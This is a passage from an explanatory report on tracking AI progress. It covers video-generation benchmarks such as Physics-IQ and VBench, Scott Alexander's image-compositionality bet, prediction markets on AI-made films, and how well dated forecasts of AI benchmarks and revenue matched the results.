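Video adds movement, which can go wrong even if every frame looks perfect. VBench, a set of tests from 2024, separately scores qualities such as smooth motion, flicker, whether a person's appearance stays the same and whether the clip matches the prompt. A model can do well on several of these with a scene in which almost nothing happens. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of success "superficial faithfulness". Their newer version, *VBench-2.0*, has 18 measures in five categories and covers human movement, common sense and physics, which they consider the next challenge for models that already produce clean and attractive clips.

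Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, compares generated videos with footage of real physical events. The team filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the way, from three angles. A model is given the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that opening, and has to generate the next five seconds. A program then compares the generated clip with the real one by where, when and how much things move, and by how closely the pixels match. The team filmed every experiment twice because even real dominoes never fall in quite the same way. A score of 100 means that the generated clip matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

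The best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored the lowest, 10.0, although its videos were the most realistic. The researchers measured realism by showing an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a real and a generated clip and asking which was generated. Gemini identified Sora's clips only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86.9% for the least realistic model's clips. In one Runway Gen 3 clip, a burning match touches a glass of water and a lit candle appears from nowhere, though each frame looks fine on its own.

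Realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated across the eight models, but eight is too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Another possible reason Sora came last is that its videos often cut to a new camera angle, against instructions, which the scoring penalises heavily. Motamed and colleagues expected a version of Sora with a steady camera to score substantially higher.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found faults in the test. Of the 198 prompts, 69 were unclear or wrong, and 59 of the real videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both, changed the scoring and tested six newer models. Wan 2.2 ranked first under the old rules but third under the new ones, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Wan 2.2 scored 35.4 under the old rules, compared with 22.8 for the best model working from a single frame in the original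 study, so there had been some progress, but the best models were still far from 100.

Their most troubling result for anyone tracking progress is that Sora 2's score, with the original prompts and scoring, fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but repeated runs of the same model in April differed by only about a point. Rewritten prompts that reduced unwanted camera movement raised the April score to 25.3. OpenAI most likely changed something about the service, though Rädsch and colleagues don't identify the cause. A researcher comparing Sora 2 with the original Sora, which scored 10.0, would have found a fourfold increase in October but a gain of only 2.7 points in April.

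### Video models on tasks with a right answer

Video generators can also do some tasks with correct answers. In the Google DeepMind study *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one. They say the model had no specific training for almost any of these tasks. They tried 62 kinds of task 12 times each and judged the results themselves, counting even one success as a sign that the model had the ability. They measured performance quantitatively on seven further tasks.

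Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%. Both figures count a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model with only a 14% chance of success on each attempt would solve 78% of them within ten attempts. Veo 3 may therefore have been far from reliable, but the gap between the two models is still large. Google announced them five months apart and released them about three months apart.

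Veo 3 was still behind specialised programs. At tracing the edges of objects it scored 0.77, again with the best of ten attempts, against 0.90 for the best dedicated system. Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 to 64 percentage points, so a later study with better prompts could report a large gain from the same model. Because Google's software rewrites each prompt with a language model before passing it to the video model, some of the solutions, such as those to Sudoku puzzles, probably came from the language model. But Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

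### Which properties can be followed for years

The easiest properties to track are those with physical units. A clip's length, for example, can be measured without a judge, though a longer clip isn't necessarily better. Wiedemer and colleagues' clips from 2025 were eight seconds long. By November 2026, standard lengths were 15 to 30 seconds and buyers expected sound, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

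Prompt-following can be tracked too, if the same people judge old and new images together. The rise from 42.5% to 93.1% on GenEval is good evidence because Kamath and colleagues collected all the human judgements in one study, so changing standards can't explain it. Future researchers can also rescore saved images beside newer ones, using the best judge available by then. For a commercial service like Sora 2, saved clips may be the only reliable record of what the model could do at launch.

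Votes collected in different years need a correction for changing standards. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift in "both are bad" votes from some pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it from the results for other pairs. That cut the average upward trend from 1.4 percentage points a month to 0.2. An image arena could do the same if it kept collecting votes on a few old models.

Realism is harder to track over a long period, because the measure stops showing progress once people or programs can only guess which picture is real. Sora was already close to that point with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, while its physics score was 10 out of 100. Beauty and originality have no such limit to aim at, and a higher rating in 2026 than in 2023 may partly reflect a change in voters' tastes.

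## Image and video models against earlier expectations

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that AI would learn to draw complicated scenes correctly within three years, and he won. He had first guessed it would take a few months, while his opponent thought the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI. Both were wrong, as were forecasters who expected Alexander to win in 2023. For video, the longest record of expectations is the price of a prediction market on AI-made films. That price hardly moved after one release that amazed many people.

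### The terms of the bet

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, often drew everything a prompt mentioned but combined it wrongly. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew the shapes and colours in the wrong arrangement. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts as the words describe. Alexander expected such failures "to go away with a few months of future research". A commenter, Vitor, thought solving them would take human-level AI and offered to bet on it.

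Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Alexander's blog, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the two would give the best available image model five prompts:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, the raven holding a key in its mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
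4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, one or more of the images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Ten attempts per prompt is a generous allowance. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) tested the model on 14 difficult prompts. For five of them, at least one of the ten images was fully right, but no prompt produced ten fully right images. If each image has only a 10% chance of being right, a model has a 65% chance of passing any one of Alexander's prompts and a 77% chance of winning him the bet.

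### The premature victory

DALL-E 2 had failed all five of Alexander's prompts, but Google staff ran them through two unreleased models, Imagen and Parti. The prompts used robots instead of people because Imagen would not generate people. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory, judging that Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts, those for the cat, the llama and the basketball. He noted that Google had announced Imagen before he made the bet. He also became more confident that ordinary progress can solve very hard problems.

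Surge AI, a data-labelling company, showed the same pictures to ten of its raters. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on the llama, because the "bell" looked like a globe, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge also asked people who hadn't seen the prompts to describe the pictures. None of the published descriptions mentioned a cathedral, a bell on a tail or a fox wearing lipstick. Someone who knows the prompt can easily see what it asks for in an ambiguous shape, and Alexander also had money at stake.

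Surge's comparison of Imagen with DALL-E 2 is even less favourable to Alexander's claim. Twenty raters preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on the other two, whereas Alexander had scored the comparison 3–0 for Imagen.

Gary Marcus criticized Alexander's method in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022), objecting that five prompts were too few, that no student gets ten tries at every exam question, and that Alexander had tested several models and reported the best. He preferred Winoground, a benchmark on which models have to match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order. People scored about 90% on it, and models did little better than chance.

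Alexander retracted his claim after seeing Surge's analysis. He accepted that five examples justify only limited confidence, but still thought Imagen's pictures were some evidence of progress. He also rejected the suggestion that Google had set him up, since he had begged for the test himself. Vitor agreed with Marcus that counting the best of ten made the test too easy. He still defended the bet as a way to make intuitions falsifiable and stop people from changing the standard afterwards.

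### Three years of scores

| Date | Model | Score | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1/5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Alexander |

In January 2024, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024), by Surge's founder, reported on two newer models. DALL-E 3 got nine of its ten cats right and two of its ten farmers, but none of the other 30 images, for a success rate of 22%. If those successes had been spread evenly over the five prompts, the model would almost certainly have won the bet. Passing therefore depended on handling many kinds of scene, and much less on handling any one of them reliably.

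Forecasters had expected more by then. In 2022, Metaculus asked whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*), and the community forecast stood at 90%. None did, so the forecast had a surprisal of 3.3 bits, about seven times the expected surprisal of a 90% forecast. Alexander cites a figure of 62% from prediction markets. Some of the error may have come from misjudging how strict Chen would be. Still, the recorded forecast was too optimistic about image generation, a field famous for exceeding expectations.

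Google's Imagen 3 passed in December 2024 by Alexander's own scoring. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, gave the model 4/5 based on only four images per prompt. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline. On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

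Because the judges changed, the table is a poor measure of the pace between its first and last rows. Surge might have failed Imagen 3, and Alexander might have passed DALL-E 3. The first and last rows are much more reliable, since nobody disputes that DALL-E 2 failed or that GPT-4o passed. A pass took at least two years longer than the "few months" Alexander originally guessed, but it didn't require the human-level AI that Vitor had thought necessary. The bet included no probabilities, so it can't be used to judge how surprised either man should have been.

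### Whether GPT-4o had mastered composition

Marcus conceded that Alexander had won, but did not accept his post's implication that AI had "mastered" compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accused him of proving a modest claim and taking credit for a much larger one. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company could have trained its model on many similar pictures.

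He also had counterexamples. GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. In one attempt the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

Memorised prompts probably don't explain most of the improvement, though. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a picture unlikely to be in training data. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten tried modified versions of examples Marcus had used in 2022 and got a correct stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. The same commenter got many errors on a newer Marcus prompt, about a woman writing with her left hand while her watch shows 3:20. These were a few informal tests, but they suggest the model had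 learned a general skill that failed on more demanding scenes.

Alexander found the same limit when he asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The model got some of the details wrong. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expects models to overcome the limit when they can draw in stages and check the picture against the prompt. Marcus thinks the weakness is inherent in language models, and predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

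A prediction market covers a similar question about language models, whether Marcus will still be able to get them to make egregious errors in 2028. It stood at 40% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. Marcus's prediction about images was still holding up in 2026. The software developer Will Keleher asks every new image generator for an art deco spider without its left front leg. He reports in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* that this model was the first to leave out a leg, but it left out the wrong one. A pass-or-fail test would count that result as a failure and miss the improvement over earlier models.

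### A full film from one prompt

In early 2023 Alexander opened the market *Will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money. Traders bet on whether, by early 2028, an AI will be able to make a film from a prompt such as a request for a two-hour Star Trek and Star Wars crossover. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film, though it may still be recognisable as AI work as long as it is "pretty good". The AI needn't be public. Shares pay out if the answer is yes, so their price is a rough probability.

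| Date | Video news | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2024 | Before OpenAI's Sora | about 30% |
| Later in February 2024 | After Sora | about 40% |
| 3 April 2025 | Before Google's Veo 3 | 37–39% |
| 24 May 2025 | Just after Veo 3 | 38% |
| 18 April 2026 | After OpenAI announced Sora's closure | 26% |
| 10 June 2026 | – | 32% |

Sora caused more excitement than any other AI news that month, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). Yet the market's probability that the film was coming rose only from 30% to 40%. By Bayes' rule, that rise corresponds to evidence about 1.6 times as likely if the film is coming as if it isn't. Sora's effect may have been even smaller, because part of the rise could have been a recovery from a drop at the start of the year. A comment on Astral Codex Ten attributes that drop to one trader who left the site and sold everything.

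One of the largest holders of "no" shares wrote that Sora was roughly in line with expectations. The trader found the picture quality very good but the consistency very bad, with figures that sank into the ground and characters whose clothes and hair changed within a scene. The trader argued that such errors would get much worse in a film with several characters. This reaction is more informative than most because the trader had taken a position before seeing Sora. But the position concerned 2028 and included no forecast of what a video model should manage in 2024, and holding "no" shares gave the trader a reason to play the release down.

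Veo 3 made eight-second clips with sound, and traders on Manifold called it "absolutely bonkers" and "spooky good", but the market price stayed where it had been in April. One trader took this as a sign that the market was well calibrated, and another replied, correctly, that the conclusion didn't follow. The price would have stayed flat if traders had already expected a model this good by mid-2025, but also if those who raised their estimates happened to balance those who lowered theirs.

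The market is also small enough for a single trade to move the price. In April 2025, one purchase of "no" shares on Manifold lowered it from 39% to 37%. A change of two or three points after a release may therefore reflect one person's opinion.

The largest fall in the table followed OpenAI's announcement in March 2026 that it would shut down Sora and its other video products. Some traders on Manifold took this as evidence that the technology wasn't good enough, while others blamed running costs or legal risks. The shutdown removed a leading competitor but didn't make video generation technically harder for anyone else, so it was a weaker reason to expect slow progress than a failed model would have been.

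### What would count as a film

Traders have never agreed on what the question means. Some would accept any film that viewers can follow, while others expect something close to studio quality. They also disagree about what counts as one prompt. One trader would accept a system in which a language model writes the script, directs several video models and edits the result, as long as a person could order a thousand films with twenty seconds of typing per film. Another asked whether a prompt could include a huge amount of text, and someone replied that feeding in a full script shouldn't count.

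Two people could agree on exactly what AI will be able to do in 2028 and still give very different probabilities for "an AI film", because similar questions can set different standards. Manifold's *will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* requires only the standard of a famously bad film such as *The Room*, and stood at 68% in September 2024. Manifold's *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?* requires at least 90 minutes and the quality of a film with a budget above $100 million, and a survey of 100 people can settle disputes.

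People have already made feature-length films with AI, including the 95-minute *Hell Grind* and the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets*, according to a mid-2026 forecast by FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasters. The makers of both generated thousands of clips by hand and edited heavily, and reviewers complained of nonsensical plots and awkward dialogue. FutureSearch called it "highly improbable" that a single prompt would produce a studio-quality film by early 2028, though it thought a major lab might combine language, video, voice and music models into one automatic system.

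Work on such systems continued after the June price. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio, and users can extend the clips several times (Kobsik, 2026). The director Neill Blomkamp had made a 13-minute film entirely with the previous version. In September, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* introduced a team of AI agents that produces longer stories while keeping characters consistent.

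A two-hour film would need 240 clips of 30 seconds. If each clip had a 99% chance of being free of serious continuity errors, the whole film would have only a 9% chance. A system that could find its own bad clips and redo them would do much better. Progress on the film question therefore depends heavily on planning and checking, which viewers can't judge from one excellent clip.

### Will Smith eating spaghetti

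In 2023, a Reddit user posted an AI-generated video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. In the video, made with the open model ModelScope, his face was distorted, his hands looked strange, and the pasta seemed to move by itself. It became a joke, and then a test that people repeated with new models. Flash's *Δύο videos του Wil Smith με διαφορά 3 χρόνων* (2026), a Greek news report, compares the original with a February 2026 version made with Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. In the new clip, Smith sits in a modern dining room, gestures naturally and seems to talk to someone across the table.

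Spaghetti is hard to depict because it is thin, shiny and flexible, and has to touch a fork, fingers and lips without merging into them. 24sata's *Znate li kakve veze ima Will Smith koji jede špagete*, a Croatian article, gives these reasons but acknowledges that this is not a scientific test. The newer clip is visibly far better, without the obvious errors of 2023. This is good evidence that models have become much better at depicting people and moving objects.

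Images and clips posted online are poor evidence of how fast the models improved, because nobody fixed the rules for making them. One person may post a first attempt and another the best of fifty, perhaps made with reference pictures or editing. People who post a clip to show how far AI has come are also likely to choose a good one. *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, uses a more consistent method. It compares images made from 2022 to 2025 with the prompt "otter on a plane using wifi", always taking the best of the first four. The otter went from melted fur to excellent photorealism. Taking the best of four still makes every model look better than its typical output, but the selection rule is similar each year.

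Developers also have a reason to train for the spaghetti prompt, as they do for any famous benchmark. Even if they don't, the internet now contains many more videos of this scene than in 2023, including a parody that Smith made himself. A new model might therefore be better at generating Smith eating spaghetti than a stranger eating noodle soup. Testers could check this by running the famous prompt alongside new variants, with the same number of attempts for each. Without that comparison, viewers can't tell from the clips whether models have improved generally or just learned this scene.

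### Showcase clips and rising standards

The video models of early 2026 drew strong reactions, but most of these were not measured against an earlier forecast. Fast Company's *China’s new AI video tools close the uncanny valley for good* described clips from Kling 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as "truly indistinguishable from film". Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) called Seedance 2.0 "clearly a leap ahead" of every other model based on influencers' samples, before an independent ranking fully covered it.

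Clips that go viral are a selected sample. If enough people use a model, it can fill a page with superb clips even if only one in a hundred is superb, and the best clips online can improve as the number of users grows, even if the model stays the same. Developers also select what they show. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) presented Seedance 2.5 in July with a short film the company chose, and promised a more natural look than is common in AI video. That promise suggests that AI video had not already become indistinguishable from film in February.

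Attractive pictures can also hide errors. In Chen's 2024 test, none of Midjourney's 50 images matched its prompt, although Chen admired the look of such pictures. In Surge's earlier comparison of how accurately two models followed a prompt, one rater praised DALL-E 2 because its style was "so much cleaner and satisfying". On Physics-IQ, Sora's clips were also less accurate than their looks suggested.

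After models pass a test, critics usually propose a harder one. Alexander complains that this moves the goalposts, while Marcus replies that he always meant the general ability, not five particular sentences. Both can be right, because a harder test is a sensible way to find out what models still can't do, and models that fail it have still made progress on the old one.

After sharing a three-minute AI clip based on the *Odyssey*, Elon Musk wrote on 22 July 2026 that Grok Imagine, his company's video generator, would make a full-length and "historically accurate" film of Homer's poem before the end of the year. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Says That Grok AI Will Remake Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) found the clip's dialogue wooden and pointed out that the poem includes ghosts and one-eyed giants, so it is unclear what historical accuracy would require.

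On 23 October the company released a seven-minute first episode. Antena 3's *Elon Musk a lansat primul episod din „Odiseea” generat de Grok* (2026) reports that AI generated all of it, but the company credited a studio and a human director with creative collaboration. The episode would be too short to meet the terms of Alexander's film question, and probably had too much human input. Musk's wording doesn't rule out human help, but requires a full-length film by 31 December.

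## Dated forecasts compared with results

Since 2021, several organisations have asked people to forecast AI progress and later checked the results. In 2022, skilled forecasters greatly underestimated how well language models would perform, and AI researchers probably did too. Forecasts of more recent benchmark scores have ranged from almost exact to much too low, depending on who made them. Forecasters in the same exercises also overestimated some things, including public concern about AI, so they couldn't have fixed their errors by raising every forecast.

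### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether models can recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether they can classify small pictures altered to fool them. The forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, and each question carried $5,000 in prizes. Steinhardt gives the first year's results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

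| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The forecasters gave probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tails. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, they had thought even a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The vision test results were off-centre but unremarkable.

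Nearly all of the MATH error came from one paper. Google published it within a day of the deadline, reporting a score of 50.3% for its Minerva model. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished one of about 20%. If Google had waited until July, the contest would have recorded a mild overestimate. A forecast error measured on a single date can therefore depend as much on the date as on the pace of research.

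Timing doesn't fully excuse the forecasters. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years later. The Hypermind forecasters had predicted 52% for 2025. Steinhardt found that number startlingly high at the time and wasn't sure his own range would have reached even 50%. He thinks the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than he did, but has no recorded forecasts to prove it.

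Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter, which partly explains the size of the surprise on MMLU. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, guessed that without the limit, his 90% interval would have had a 40% chance of including the MMLU result. He thought removing the limit wouldn't have helped him on MATH, and called his own prediction there "quite poor".

The MATH paper had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and had warned that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Few people had yet tried to find any. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. A forecaster who had looked up a few such histories might still have expected about 13% on MATH, but given much more probability to far higher scores.

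### The second year

After the first results came in, Steinhardt registered his own predictions for mid-2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. These forecasts were much closer than the previous year's, though two results are too few to show that a forecaster is well calibrated.

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts on the same two benchmarks. According to the summary in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, and the Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress the most. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Hypermind forecasts dated from 2021, whereas Steinhardt made his after seeing Minerva. Some of his advantage came from having an extra year of information.

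The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a better comparison, because the groups in it forecast at the same time.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Over four months, they made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

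By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
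| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' surprisal over the four outcomes totals 15 bits, and the experts' totals 9. If the outcomes were independent, the experts would have given the combination about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. They weren't independent, since better reasoning in language models helps on all of them. The ratio is under 4 on the olympiad question alone. The experts clearly did better on AI, but how much better depends on how many separate events one counts the four outcomes as.

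The benchmark questions may also have had very few expert respondents. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's long-run AI questions, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If the benchmark questions drew similar numbers, two or three people with different views could have changed the experts' figures substantially.

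Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two trivial rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH. A forecaster's rank in such a tournament depends heavily on how many questions are about things that are changing fast.

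The participants made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The participants were therefore not conservative about technology in general. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

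Team discussions brought the superforecasters' forecasts closer together, but not the experts'. The tournament defined "advanced AI" by a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. Over the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters ended at 2060 and the experts at 2046. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from one another or because they merely deferred to one another. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence article who had talked with superforecasters suspected deference. If that is right, their agreement is much weaker evidence than thirty separate opinions would be.

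The tournament results do not show that the more accurate short-run forecasters are more trustworthy about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The long-run answers were also sensitive to wording. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists. In a follow-up survey that defined artificial general intelligence differently, they gave a 13% chance that it would exist by 2070.

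### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 replied. They were mostly junior people with some AI experience and a strong belief in fast progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI published the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
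|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

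The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, but both are less impressive than they look. OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% at about the time people were answering, so those who knew about it had to predict only a further 17-point rise. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other late-2025 models might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the test's estimated maximum, probably without checking it.

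Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Several argued that companies trained hard for this benchmark and that scores rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve. Both points were sound, and Epoch AI isn't sure why the record stopped at 81%. Errors in the questions probably don't explain it, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

The OSWorld forecast was off by 12.6 percentage points, nearly twice the 7.1-point error on SWE-bench Verified. On the S-curve's capability scale, with α at 1, the errors are almost the same size, with the OSWorld forecast 0.57 units too low and the SWE-bench Verified forecast 0.55 too high. Epoch AI had described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. A later correction of that score to 72.6% doubled the error.

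Of all the benchmarks, Cybench had the least accurate forecasts. Of the few dozen people who explained their answers, some ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked. Others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. This second group was predicting what companies would publish, so its error has little to do with how fast models improved.

Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most respondents doubted that models would give real help to novices trying to make such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. If the decisions were independent, the median forecasts imply about a 12% chance of that, so the result was mildly surprising.

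Revenue was the largest underestimate. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure accounts for perhaps $3 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

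These forecasters were among the most bullish, yet they predicted about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the sceptics in the group. The sceptics were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecast's range matters as well as its median. Late in 2024, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For numerical questions, he asked for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was about the share of human contestants that the best available AI would beat in a well-known programming contest, and anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100%". Carlini (2025) pointed out in *AI forecasting retrospective* that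 the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can contain the result, whatever it is.

Carlini could identify the forecasters' overconfidence before any question had been resolved. A group can miss one question together and still be well calibrated overall, but he saw the same overconfidence on all 30 questions. It affected both people who expected human-level AI soon and people who thought language models would never be useful.

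Overconfidence makes surprises more common even if progress matches expectations on average. Suppose results scatter in a bell curve around a forecaster's median, but her 90% ranges are half as wide as they should be. Results will fall outside those ranges 41% of the time instead of 10%, and half of these surprises will be models that did worse than she expected. If she hears mainly about the models that did better, she may well conclude that AI is progressing faster than she forecast.

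### Todd's eighteen months

In October 2026 Todd compared AI forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

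Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He joined the panel in August 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Most forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
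| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts are the most instructive, because AI Digest's respondents had answered nearly the same question. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for the end of that year was 40%. More than six months later, with more evidence, most of the LEAP panel expected less than 32% for a date a year further out. The record at the end of 2025 was about 40%. Unless the two questions counted scores differently, progress on the benchmark badly surprised most of the LEAP panel but hardly surprised AI Digest's respondents. Epoch AI's repairs to the test in 2026 may have inflated the later score of 94%, but models had beaten the LEAP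 forecasts before the repairs.

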